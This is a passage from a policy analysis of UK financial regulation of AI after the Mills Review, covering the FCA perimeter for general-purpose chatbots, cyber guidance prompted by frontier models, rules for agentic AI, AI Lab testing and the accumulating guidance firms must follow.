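The authorities had a chance to apply the existing rules to a new AI risk before Mills reported. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that month that the model posed major cybersecurity risks. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, at his request, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body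 he chairs.

On 15 May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury issued a joint statement. They judged that the most advanced models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, and do it faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They told firms to take active steps in five areas:

- **Governance.** Boards should understand the risks well enough to set a direction, and spending should reflect the threat, including the threat to old systems that suppliers no longer support.
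- **Vulnerabilities.** Firms should be able to find, rank and fix many more flaws, more quickly and with automation where appropriate.
- **Suppliers.** Firms should know which outside software they use, including open-source software, and be ready to fix flaws in it at scale.
- **Protection.** They should limit what an attacker can reach, and consider AI-enabled defences that work as fast as the attacks.
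- **Recovery.** They should be able to restore services quickly after an attack.

The authorities added that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), agreed that there were no new requirements but saw the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing ones. A bank that ignored the statement would find it hard to argue after an attack that it could not have foreseen one.

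This is probably the best evidence that the authorities can respond quickly under technology-neutral rules, because they took only weeks and didn't have to consult on a rule. The advice also carries risks. A bank that installs fixes faster has less time to test them, and a bad fix can cause an outage. AI-enabled defences may also come from the same few developers, which would increase the dependence that worries Mills.

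Firms may also be unable to buy the best defences. 中财网 reported that in July only a few institutions in the UK, mainly branches of American banks, had access to Anthropic's Mythos, and that the large British banks had no firm date for getting it. Anthropic said it was gradually extending access outside the US. The rules can't require a developer to sell a bank the tool that finds its flaws, though they can require the bank to fix those flaws quickly.

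When oversight of the cloud companies began in July, Breeden said that critical suppliers "can introduce new forms of systemic risk". She was talking about suppliers in general, but in April she had told MPs that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests of the financial system.

### Liability for AI that a lender can't audit

Carl Ireland, head of regulatory risk at the consultancy Jaywing, thinks the review leaves lenders in an unfair position. They carry the liability for outside AI that they can't fully audit or control, he writes in *The Mills Review: a smart long-term plan with a near-term problem* (2026), while the companies that train it fall outside the FCA's perimeter. He also thinks Mills lacks urgency about cyber attacks, and most of the recommendations do look further ahead. But Mills discusses the Mythos discoveries on page 75, so Ireland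 is wrong that they came too late for the review.

The survey supports Ireland's description of the problem. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. According to Wraight, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for third-party AI.

Mills accepts that parts of a model's behaviour may be outside a firm's direct control, but says on page 103 that firms and individuals "remain accountable for outcomes". He wants the FCA to work with developers to make models easier to explain and check, but doesn't propose moving any liability to the developers.

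This seems right for harm to a bank's own customers, because they didn't choose the model and usually can't sue its developer, while the bank can decide what to use it for. Ireland's practical advice is consistent with this. He tells lenders to test their particular use of an outside model and put firm limits around it, rather than try to validate the whole model.

His complaint is stronger for small lenders and for shared failures. A large bank may be able to insist on notice of changes and reserved capacity, but a small lender will often have to accept the developer's standard terms or do without. Mills also concedes on page 99 that no single firm may be able to fully mitigate the failure of a major developer. It is reasonable to hold a lender responsible for having a back-up plan, but much less reasonable to blame it because hundreds of other firms chose the same developer.

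## Do the existing rules reach ChatGPT and other general-purpose AI tools?

A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model is responsible for what the chatbot tells customers, but if a customer asks ChatGPT the same question directly, there may be no regulated firm involved. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. The existing rules therefore don't cover many of the conversations people now have with AI about money, though they may cover AI agents that move money.

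### What brings a company inside the perimeter

A company needs FCA authorisation if it meets three conditions. It must carry on an activity the Treasury has specified in legislation, such as advising on investments or arranging deals in them. The activity must relate to a specified product or investment, such as a personal pension. The company must act "by way of business", which Mills explains as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. A man who tells his sister to move her pension isn't acting by way of business. Carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a criminal offence.

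None of the conditions depends on the technology or the kind of company involved. Mills writes that the FCA can regulate an activity whether a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist" carries it out.

Whether advice is regulated depends heavily on the product, however. Advising someone to buy a particular investment fund is a regulated activity, but advising them to open a particular savings account isn't, because the rules on investment advice don't cover ordinary deposits. A saver who paid an unregulated human consultant to find a better account could have little more protection than one who asked Claude.

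For investments and pensions, the most important boundary for customers is the one between advice and guidance. Regulated advice is a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, and a firm needs authorisation to give it. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without telling the customer which to choose. Only about 9% of consumers get traditional regulated advice, and firms that want to help the rest have to be careful that their guidance doesn't become a personal recommendation.

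Targeted support, which began in April 2026, lets a regulated firm recommend something to a group of customers with common characteristics, to help them with important pension and investment decisions. The firm needs permission to offer it but doesn't have to assess each customer as fully as an adviser would.

### One pension question, three providers

Diane, a hypothetical saver, is 60 and has £80,000 in a personal pension. She can take a quarter of it, £20,000, tax-free. She also owes £9,000 on credit cards at 24% interest. She wants to know whether to take the £20,000 now and where to invest the rest.

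A regulated adviser has to ask about her income, debts, plans and attitude to losses before recommending anything. He would learn about the credit cards, which cost her about £2,160 a year, and might tell her to withdraw £9,000 to clear the debt and leave the rest invested. He must explain in writing why this suits her. If the advice proves unsuitable, she can complain to his firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If the firm has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay her instead.

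A pension company offering targeted support first defines a group, such as people aged 55 to 65 who have less than £100,000 and want some cash but no regular income yet. It works out a suggestion that suits such people, perhaps to take only the cash they need and put the rest in a mixed fund, and checks that Diane belongs to the group. The suggestion is reasonable for her, but it may not deal with her credit cards. The Consumer Duty applies, and she can go to the ombudsman.

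Diane could also describe her finances to a general-purpose AI tool. If she mentions the cards, it may well tell her to pay them off first, and its answer could be more useful to her than the pension company's. It could also get a tax rule wrong in the same confident tone. Assuming the company behind the tool isn't authorised, it doesn't owe her the Consumer Duty and has no obligation to check that the tool's answer suits her.

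| | Regulated adviser | Targeted support | General-purpose AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Diane gets | A recommendation for her | A suggestion for people like her | An answer that may be tailored to her |
| Main duties | Suitability rules and the Consumer Duty | Targeted support rules and the Consumer Duty | General consumer and data-protection law |
| If it goes wrong | The firm, then the ombudsman; the compensation scheme may help if the firm fails | The firm, then the ombudsman; the compensation scheme may help if the firm fails | The AI company, then the courts |

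Mills accepts that consumer law may sometimes provide redress for harm from AI outside the perimeter. But Diane would have to show that the AI company had broken the law or its contract with her, despite terms of use that probably include a warning not to rely on the answers. The ombudsman is free and decides cases on what is fair and reasonable, which would be much easier for her to show.

These differences depend on who provides the answer, even though the model may be the same in all three cases. If the pension company's app runs on the model behind ChatGPT, Diane still has all her rights against the pension company.

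### Is the chatbot giving advice?

Gareth Fatchett, of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, doubts that the third column of the table is right. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), he disputes the FCA's view that people who use general-purpose AI aren't receiving regulated advice, though he accepts that there are "genuine legal complications".

The FCA's view makes sense for many conversations. If Diane asks how pension withdrawals work, a correct answer is guidance, whoever gives it. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant hasn't set up a pensions advice business just because some customers ask about pensions.

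It is harder to defend when the tool tells Diane to move her £80,000 into a named company's plan. An adviser who said this would clearly be giving regulated advice. The AI company answers such questions every day and charges many of its users a subscription, so its activity looks fairly continuous and commercial. Since 2018, investment advice from most authorised firms has counted as regulated only if it includes a personal recommendation. Unauthorised companies didn't get this concession, so advising on the merits of a particular investment can be enough to bring them inside the perimeter.

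The AI company's better arguments are probably that pensions are incidental to its business, or that text generated by a model isn't the company's own advice. A court might accept either. Mills treats the question as open, since he wants legal experts to examine how the "by way of business" condition applies to general-purpose tools and how the advice boundary works in conversation.

The distinction between general and purpose-built tools is useful in the meantime because it makes clear that a start-up selling an AI pensions adviser should expect to need authorisation. It will work less well if the general tools add features for managing money. A company could then offer much the same service as the start-up through a product that is still general-purpose because it has many other uses.

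### What people believe about their protection

The main evidence that this matters is Mills's consumer survey in April. About 26% of respondents trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Asked about a case in which such a tool had advised someone on investment options, only 40% correctly said that there was no formal route to redress, EconoTimes reported. The other 60% did not necessarily all expect protection, since some may not have known.

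One in five said they would probably or definitely use an AI tool that could act on its own within instructions or goals they had set. Mills found demand was strongest where choices feel complex or the stakes are high, particularly in debt advice, pensions and investments.

With more than 5,000 respondents, chance should move the figures by only a point or two. A bigger problem is that stated intentions are weak evidence of behaviour. Respondents could say "probably" about a product that isn't yet on sale without connecting a bank account or risking any savings. The 20% is therefore decent evidence that the idea doesn't put everyone off, but it would be a poor forecast of how many people will use such tools in 2030. The finding on redress is more solid because it measures what people know now.

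In a smaller survey in July, the FCA asked 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some about what they had already done. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. The respondents were young and already interested in investing, so the share for the whole population must be much lower.

According to EconoTimes, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, gives 40% for young investors. On either figure, a large minority of young people, who use these tools heavily, mistakenly think they have regulatory protection.

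### Three worries about the perimeter

Mills considers the foundation of the regulatory perimeter "broadly sound". Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) highlights his qualification that pressure arises mainly where general-purpose AI is involved. He has three worries about general-purpose AI.

He is concerned that influence over people's finances is moving outside the regulatory perimeter. A general-purpose tool can shape what Diane understands and which options she considers without clearly carrying on a regulated activity. If she then buys a poor product directly from a pension company, that company may have done nothing wrong, and the provider of the tool that led her there has very few duties to her.

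The second worry is unequal obligations. Regulated firms told Mills they can't give the personalised support that unregulated AI tools already offer. Diane's pension company knows her balance, age and investments, but it can only make a suggestion for her group unless it is willing to give full advice. Firms have a commercial interest in saying this, but the table above suggests they have a point.

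Regulators could reduce this inequality by putting more duties on AI companies or by letting regulated firms tell customers more. Mills is interested in both. If AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors, he wants the FCA to consider adjusting targeted support so that firms can use AI to tailor help to individual customers. That might bring people back to regulated firms, but it wouldn't help those who stay with ChatGPT.

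He also worries that new ways of making money, such as referral fees, paid placement and steering customers towards preferred providers, will blur the boundary. Suppose an AI company earns £100 whenever a user opens a pension with provider A, and nothing for provider B. If a million users ask about pensions and 2% open one with A, the company makes £2 million. That gives it a reason to rank A first, and users may not be able to tell whether the fee affected the ranking.

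Payments like these could bring the AI company closer to regulation, because UK law also restricts arranging deals and promoting investments. An unauthorised company generally needs an authorised firm to approve an invitation to invest. The firm can check a poster or an email before it goes out, but an AI tool's promotion might appear partway through a long conversation, in words that nobody wrote or saw beforehand, so it is hard to see what the firm would approve. Mills wants the FCA to look at this too.

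### Strain at the third level

Mills thinks the regulatory perimeter works well only at level 1 of his autonomy spectrum, where AI supplies information when someone asks for it. At level 2, AI begins to influence choices by comparing and ranking products. At level 3, its personalised recommendations are likely to resemble regulated activity, which Mills marks as an emerging pressure point. By level 4, he considers the gap a full pressure point. At level 5, AI platforms may have become the main gateway to financial services, so the perimeter may no longer cover the companies with the most influence.

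He thinks the boundary between advice and guidance holds slightly longer. It is clear at levels 1 and 2, more complex at level 3 and under pressure at level 4. At level 5 he sees a risk of regulatory arbitrage, where companies could in effect provide financial management while avoiding the rules for it.

Financial firms' caution about autonomy doesn't help here, because the consumer decides how to use a general-purpose tool. Diane can go from level 1 to level 3 today by asking which option to pick instead of what the options are, and no firm has to deploy anything for her to do that.

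### The review Mills asked for

Mills's first recommendation is that the FCA consider a review of how large language models outside its regulatory perimeter affect people's finances. He wanted it finished within three to six months of his report, between 6 October 2026 and 6 January 2027.

The review would cover how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how much autonomy they give the tools. It would look for harm to consumers and effects on competition and growth. Lawyers would examine how the current rules and the FCA's perimeter guidance apply, and where there are gaps.

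Mills sets out three possible results:

- **Amend the guidance.** The FCA could explain, for example, when a chatbot's answer becomes a personal recommendation. This is quick, but it can't bring in an activity that the law leaves out.
- **Ask the government to change the perimeter.** The Treasury could specify a new activity or redraw an old one. This could give Diane access to the ombudsman, but it would take longer and might lead some AI companies to stop answering questions about money in the UK.
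- **Keep the current approach.** This would be reasonable if the review found little harm, or found that the tools do more good than harm to people who would never pay for advice.

In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to keep checking whether a perimeter based on activities still works. He also recommends that it continuously monitor how much people rely on AI, talk to AI companies early about their business plans, and have graduated tools for stepping in without requiring full authorisation.

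### The Designated Activities Regime and other powers

The Designated Activities Regime, which Parliament created in 2023, is the main graduated tool. The Treasury designates an activity, and the FCA can then write rules for anyone who carries it on, even if they have no FCA authorisation. The Treasury has used it for short selling, a way to bet that a share price will fall. A fund that sells shares short must follow the short-selling rules but doesn't become subject to the whole Handbook by doing so.

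The Treasury could, for instance, designate the activity of recommending particular pension products through an automated tool. The FCA might then make AI-specific rules requiring the company to test the tool's answers, keep records and tell users plainly what protection they have. Diane wouldn't automatically gain access to the ombudsman, but the tool might be less likely to mislead her.

The FCA can currently recommend an activity, but the Treasury decides whether to designate it. Mills suggests that the FCA eventually ask for direct powers under the regime, presumably so it could designate activities itself. This would be faster, but it would let a regulator decide part of its own remit, and ministers may be reluctant to give up that power.

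The other powers he wants are in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Under the Act, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide that a company has treated consumers unfairly and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without first going to court. This power might be the right one if an AI company advertised its chatbot as a replacement for a regulated adviser and hid that users had no redress. The Act also lets the CMA set rules of conduct for the most powerful digital companies, which could be relevant if one of them sold the top place in its pension recommendations.

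Giving the FCA the same powers would put them with people who know pensions and loans well, but it could also leave two regulators pursuing the same company over the same chatbot. More immediately, Mills suggests that the FCA strengthen its cooperation agreements with the CMA and other bodies that already have powers outside the perimeter, and this seems the better place to start.

### Would the FCA regulate AI models directly?

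Some headlines on 6 July went further than Mills did. Stanciuc (2026) reported Mills's findings under the headline *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*. "Weigh" is fair, since the review could lead to a request to change the perimeter, but "directly" is misleading.

Regulating a model directly would normally mean setting rules for how its developer trains, tests and releases it, whatever people use it for. Mills is asking about particular uses. Even if the Treasury widened the perimeter, financial rules could apply to a model when it recommends a pension but not when the same model plans a holiday. Mills's request for stronger powers over critical suppliers comes closer to regulating models directly, because that regime deals with the supplier as a company, but he didn't propose licensing models.

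### Little sign of the review by December

By early December 2026, the FCA had apparently not announced a separate perimeter review or published results from one, with about a month left before Mills's outer deadline. In October, the FCA's Jessica Rusu said the regulator was taking six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes, which doesn't identify the seventh. The FCA may therefore be examining the perimeter without calling it a review, or the perimeter review may be the recommendation it left out.

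One of the three results already looked unlikely. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said on 22 October that the FCA would not advocate legislative change on AI despite the risks. Changing the perimeter requires legislation, and so would most of the new powers. It is odd that the FCA ruled out asking for a change before publishing the evidence that would show whether one is necessary.

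The FCA instead asked AI companies to explain the limits of what their models produce. Rusu made the request in her October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), and Grice quotes her as asking for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". The FCA set no deadline and, by its own description of its remit, can't make a general-purpose provider comply.

Disclaimers could correct the false belief that these tools are regulated, if people read them. They would probably work best when a user asks which product to choose, since people soon stop noticing a line that appears under every answer. Diane would then know that she can't go to the ombudsman, but she would still bear the loss if the answer was wrong.

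OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have responded publicly to Mills's recommendation or to Rusu's request. Consumer groups don't seem to have made a prominent response either, which is more surprising because they had told Mills about people already losing out.

Leaders of wealth and advice businesses broadly welcomed the Mills Review, according to Investment Week's *FCA’s AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026), especially the parts on how firms could use AI to make advice cheaper or offer other kinds of guidance. Sanders (2026), in *‘An essential guiding light for firms’*, found a similar welcome, along with warnings that regulators and firms needed to be aligned. These businesses would gain from freer use of AI and from tighter rules on their unregulated competitors. Matthew Gregory, a partner at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, told International Adviser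 that the regulatory perimeter was one of two parts of the framework under pressure in the near term, and described the review Mills wanted as urgent.

### Agents that move money

The FCA was firmer about AI agents. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer them. A company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*.

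According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Companies have to work out which of these activities need authorisation. Some products may need it at launch, and others may need it later as they develop. Albu also reports that the FCA was already talking to companies that want to offer personal agents to UK consumers, and planned to post regular updates.

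In July, Mills had seen no technology firms trying to make financial services a core business. Four months later, Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) said that technology companies could fall under financial regulation as their products become able to arrange loans, make payments and invest. The law had not changed, which supports Mills's view that a regulatory perimeter based on activities can adapt to new technology.

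The statement is close to the first of his three results, because it explains how the existing perimeter applies. It is most useful for levels 4 and 5, where an agent carries out a transaction, and less useful for level 3, where the AI recommends and the customer acts. An agent that invests £50 a month for Diane may therefore have to be run by an authorised company, but a chatbot that persuades her to move her whole £80,000 pension may not, if she fills in the form herself.

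## What are firms getting instead of new rules?

Firms are getting examples of good and poor practice, places to test their AI, and a promise of clearer explanations of their existing duties. Only some of this had arrived by early December 2026, and none of it had added a binding duty, though the planned standards for AI agents might add one.

| Substitute | Position in early December 2026 | Does it bind firms? |
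|---|---|---|
| Good and poor practice examples | Available since 19 October | No, but the FCA can refer to them when it judges a firm |
| Clearer explanations of existing duties (recommendation 3) | Mostly still to come | Only if the FCA turns them into rules |
| AI Lab testing schemes (recommendation 4) | Running | No, firms volunteer |
| Standards for AI agents (recommendation 5) | In preparation, with no deadline | Undecided |
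| AI-assisted supervision (recommendation 6) | Planned, with some trials | No, but breaches become easier to find |

### The good and poor practice examples

The FCA published the examples it had promised in July as *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, about ten weeks before the Treasury Committee's deadline for guidance. It drew them from its supervision of firms, its conversations with the industry and its testing schemes. Through an online survey called the AI Input Zone, the FCA had also asked firms what was helping or hindering their safe use of AI and which themes the publication should address. Firms had until 19 June to answer, according to the law firm Cooley's *Busy Week for AI*.

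The law firm Latham & Watkins groups the examples into three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Its account appears in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026).

One subject in the first area is how firms test results across different groups of customers, EconoTimes reported. Suppose an insurer tests its claims chatbot on 1,000 people and 942 get the right answer. Of the 50 who speak little English, only 30 (60%) get the right answer, compared with 912 of the other 950 (96%). The insurer would miss this gap if it looked only at the overall result. Because the group is so small, the true figure for people who speak little English could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, but even 74% would be a serious problem.

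Jessica Rusu described some of the poor practice in her speech on the same day. According to Grice, she criticised tools that meet no defined need, exclude vulnerable consumers or can do less than the firm claims. A mortgage lender would be claiming too much if it advertised a chatbot for "any question about your mortgage" that could not deal with missed payments.

Grice also reports that some firms use AI to improve product design, or to route customers to staff based on how serious their complaint is. For example, a customer disputing a £3 fee might stay with the chatbot, while someone who can't pay her mortgage would reach a person at once. The firm has to test whether the chatbot can tell the two apart, because people in difficulty often don't say so directly.

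On governance, the examples deal with assigning responsibility, and Rusu said many firms were not investing enough. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone thinks firms will have to distinguish between uses of AI and introduce suitable controls for each, according to Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*. This is sensible, because an insurer that applies the same checks to its meeting-notes tool and its claims model will probably check the claims model too lightly.

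On resilience, the FCA wants firms to prepare for disruption and warns of "overreliance" on AI providers, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. The FCA also repeats that firms remain responsible for AI services they buy from others, which now affects more than half of firms' most material AI systems.

Compliance Week, which had reported "no new rules" in July, presented the examples as a way to help companies focus on areas that need improvement (Prickett, 2026, *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*). The examples can help with that, but they are less useful for deciding how much is enough. The insurer knows it should compare groups of customers, but it still has to decide how many groups to test, how many people to include in each, and whether 85% would have been acceptable where 60% was not.

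### What happens if a firm ignores them

Ignoring the examples does not break any rule, so the FCA would still have to show that the insurer breached the Consumer Duty or another binding rule before fining it.

The examples could make that easier to show, because both the Duty and the test for senior managers depend on what is reasonable. Before October, the insurer might have argued that few of its competitors compared chatbot results for different groups. It would now have to explain why it didn't follow a practice its regulator had published.

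Firms that follow the examples get some protection. The FCA's policy is not to take enforcement action over behaviour it considers in line with guidance, or other material it has published to support the Handbook, that was current at the time. The examples probably count as such material. However, a firm whose product differs from the one in an example can't be sure the FCA would accept that the example applies.

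A firm can also have good reasons to do something else. A mortgage broker with four staff, whose only AI tool summarises phone calls, doesn't need a committee to oversee it. One page naming the person who checks the summaries and listing the mistakes found might be better evidence of control than a policy copied from a bank.

Latham & Watkins expect more scrutiny from supervisors. They advise firms to compare each use of AI with the examples, be ready to prove that they meet the FCA's expectations, and review their approach regularly. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that other lawyers went further, warning of enforcement as well as supervision over failings that the FCA had detected at more than 200 companies. This is a forecast by lawyers, who would earn fees from any investigations, but it suggests that advisers think firms need to take the examples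 seriously.

### Watching how autonomous firms' AI becomes

Recommendation 3 gives work to the FCA rather than to firms. The regulator would track how far firms have moved along the autonomy spectrum and explain how their existing duties apply as they advance. It would expect firms to keep monitoring AI after they deploy it, and would judge when the framework has to change. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman told clients that the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty would stay unchanged, but that it expected clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

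Mills expects the FCA to provide clarity regularly through its supervision, authorisation and enforcement work and through the AI Lab. Enforcement is a slow and expensive way to do this. In the TSB case, other managers waited five years to learn what the chief information officer should have done.

Tracking will also need better data than the FCA has. Its main source is the survey it runs with the Bank of England every two years. By the next survey, the tasks that AI can complete could be 256 times as long if METR's recent trend continues, or about 11 times as long at the slower rate the FCA has cited. Firms won't give AI more autonomy nearly that fast, but the share of respondents reporting highly autonomous agents, which was 2% in 2026, could grow much larger before the next survey.

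Incident reports would provide a faster signal. In October Rusu said that firms' reporting of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. Suppose an AI system at a bank prepares 3,000 payments to the wrong accounts, and an employee notices before approving them. No customer has lost money, so the bank might otherwise not report it. But the FCA would want to know that the payments would have gone out if one employee had missed the error. A speech can't create a duty to report, so if the FCA wants these reports from every firm, it may need to rely on an existing reporting rule or change one.

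It would also help if the FCA decided in advance what would make it act. For example, it could commit to reviewing the Consumer Duty's approach to consent once 10% of firms let agents act for customers with a high degree of autonomy. Without such a threshold, the FCA could keep clarifying the rules long after they had stopped working well.

### Testing AI with the regulator

The FCA launched the AI Lab in October 2024, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Two of its schemes let firms test AI. The Supercharged Sandbox provides powerful computers, enriched datasets and advanced AI tools, while AI Live Testing lets firms try their systems in real-world conditions with the regulator's support and oversight (FOW, 2026). A start-up might use the sandbox to find out whether a model can spot people falling into debt. A bank that already has such a model might use Live Testing to see what happens when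 the model prompts real customers to ask for help.

Live Testing is small. In a September 2025 feedback statement, the FCA said it planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, though it might accept more if firms proposed a wide enough range of uses. It took applications for the first group from 9 July to 15 September 2025 and planned to start work with those firms in October. It expected the process to last about 12 months and promised an evaluation report at the end.

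At that size, the scheme would include 10 to 20 of the tens of thousands of firms the FCA regulates. They are also volunteers, and a firm that invites its regulator to watch is likely to be more careful than most. The FCA can learn from them how a well-run test works, but it will learn less about how AI goes wrong at firms that don't test properly.

Taking part doesn't relieve a firm of its duties. If the bank's model wrongly tells customers they can't afford their mortgage, the bank still owes them the protection of the Consumer Duty, even though an FCA official was following the test. The bank's main benefit is that it can ask the official what she thinks before it offers the service to everyone.

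Other firms benefit only if the FCA publishes what it learns. The October examples draw on both schemes. On 19 November the FCA (2026) also launched an online platform, which it called a world first, with real examples of financial firms adopting AI. The platform is meant to help firms spot trends and opportunities, so an example's inclusion doesn't necessarily mean that the FCA approves of it.

Under recommendation 4, the FCA would expand the AI Lab so that it could assess models itself. This could avoid a lot of duplicated work. If 300 lenders use the same model and each spends £50,000 on the same basic tests, they spend £15 million in total. The FCA could run those tests once and share the results, which would help small lenders most, because a developer has little reason to answer their questions.

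Lenders might wrongly treat the FCA's results as approval. A model that explains loan terms accurately in the FCA's test might do badly with a particular lender's products or customers, and the developer could change the model a week later. The FCA would have to say which version it tested and for what purpose. Each lender would still need to test the model for its own use, but it could start from the FCA's results.

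### Is the agent protocol a rule under another name?

Recommendation 5 includes a trusted agent protocol, a common set of conditions for AI agents that act on customers' behalf. Suppose a saver's agent requests a £5,000 transfer from her bank to an account elsewhere. Before paying, the bank needs to know which agent sent the request, whether she authorised this transfer, who is responsible if it goes wrong, and how to carry it out safely.

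In October, Rusu announced plans for a framework that closely matches these questions. EconoTimes lists its subjects as agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The FCA is to develop it with the industry, other regulators and the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

There is a good practical case for a shared protocol. If each of 20 banks made its own arrangement with each of 30 agent providers, they would need 600 agreements. With a common standard, each of the 50 companies would have to connect only once.

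Whether the protocol is a rule depends mainly on what happens to a firm that doesn't follow it. If the FCA puts the conditions in its Handbook, they will be AI-specific rules for the firms it regulates, even if they are part of Open Finance. If it issues them as guidance, a bank could accept agents that prove their authority in some other way.

An industry standard is harder to classify. Shops that accept card payments have to follow the card industry's data security standard because their contracts require it, although the standard isn't law. An agent protocol could work the same way. If every large bank refused to deal with agents that lacked the right credentials, a start-up outside the scheme would be shut out almost as completely as if the law had banned it. An industry body writing its own standard might also skip the consultation and cost estimate that normally come before a rule.

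So in practice the protocol would probably be a requirement, whatever the FCA calls it. That is still far from an AI rulebook, but "no AI-specific rules" may not be accurate once the protocol is in use. The FCA could reduce this concern by consulting on the conditions as it would for a rule, particularly on what they would cost small companies, since large banks and AI developers will have the most influence over the drafting.

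Mills warns that if enough people used agents, money could move continuously as each agent looked for the best result for its customer. If a million savers each kept £5,000 at one bank and used similar agents, a small cut in its interest rate could prompt them to withdraw £5 billion within hours. The protocol would make such transfers safer for each saver, but it would also make them easier, which could make the bank's funding less stable. A limit on how quickly agents can move large sums might therefore belong in the protocol too.

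### AI-assisted supervision

Under Recommendation 6, which Mills calls the Agentic Supervisory Model, the FCA would use AI to look for patterns across many firms that no single firm could see. Firms' duties would stay the same, but breaches could become easier to find.

The FCA has taken up the idea. In October it said it planned to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and acts sooner on potential problems, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. It had begun trying AI on live enforcement data by April, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026).

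Mills recommends that human supervisors keep making the decisions, and a simple example shows why they should. Suppose 100 of 10,000 firms have a serious problem. An AI tool correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 firms. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged firms have a serious problem. The tool is still very useful, because supervisors can check 585 firms instead of 10,000. But if the FCA acted on the flags automatically, most of the firms it acted against would have no serious problem.

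### Expectations without a rulebook

One criticism of this approach is that expectations are accumulating from many sources without a single rulebook to connect them. Addleshaw Goddard count five bodies that produced material relevant to AI in financial services over 18 months, each with its own mandate, legal powers and audience.

The compliance officer at a bank that wants to launch an AI savings assistant might need to read:

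- the FCA's guidance on the Consumer Duty, its 2024 AI Update and its October examples;
- the FCA's November page on AI agents;
- the PRA's principles on model risk;
- the data-protection regulator's draft guidance on automated decisions;
- the joint statement on cyber attacks by the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury.

These seven documents differ in legal force, and none is specifically about savings assistants. If she misses one, the bank may not have broken a rule, but its supervisor may still ask why it didn't do what the document recommends.

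Much of this material, like the joint statement and the October examples, formally adds nothing new. The FCA has also published findings on cyber resilience and the most advanced AI, which A&O Shearman says contain no new rules, guidance or regulatory expectations. These descriptions are probably legally accurate, but a cautious compliance officer will treat much of the material as an instruction.

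The usual reply is that regulators can revise guidance faster than rules. The FCA published its examples in October and last edited the web page containing them six weeks later, on 1 December. That edit may only have corrected a link, but the FCA could have added an example just as quickly.

This is a good defence of using guidance for details that will soon be out of date, such as how to test a particular kind of agent, but a weaker defence of spreading the guidance over so many documents. Quick changes also create work for firms, because a bank that followed the October version may need to prove later what that version contained. The FCA could solve much of these problems by keeping a dated record of changes and a single index organised by use, so the compliance officer could look up "savings assistant" and find everything relevant. This would cost little and wouldn't require a new rule.

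An FCA rulebook for AI wouldn't solve the whole problem either. The bank would still have to comply with data-protection and equality law, and it would have one more document to read unless the rulebook replaced some of the others.

Firms disagree about how much more clarification they want. TheCityUK, which represents the UK financial industry, told Mills that its members needed clarity on how existing rules apply to specific uses of AI, particularly where supply chains are complex or unregulated technology companies are involved. Some members saw value in realistic, non-binding examples. Others wanted the FCA to clarify a rule only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem.

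After the review came out, firms' advisers mostly asked for practical help. One industry commentator in Retail Banker International described the Consumer Duty as "coming under real strain" and wanted the FCA to help firms meet it. The commentator thought few firms yet designed and tested their systems for the most vulnerable customers from the start. Tamara Raoufi of the law firm TLT argued that firms should build accountability and consumer protection into their AI from the beginning.

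That advice is hard to follow without knowing what the regulator will accept. Latham & Watkins report that firms welcomed the FCA's policy of having no AI-specific rules but found the existing rules hard to apply in new and untested situations. The October examples only partly meet this need.

More detailed examples would help. For the insurer's chatbot, the FCA could describe a test, including the sample size, the results for each group of customers, the gap that made the firm delay the launch, and the changes it made before trying again. Other insurers would then know roughly how much evidence the regulator found convincing, and could still choose a different threshold if they had a good reason.

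## How does the European Union regulate the same uses of AI?

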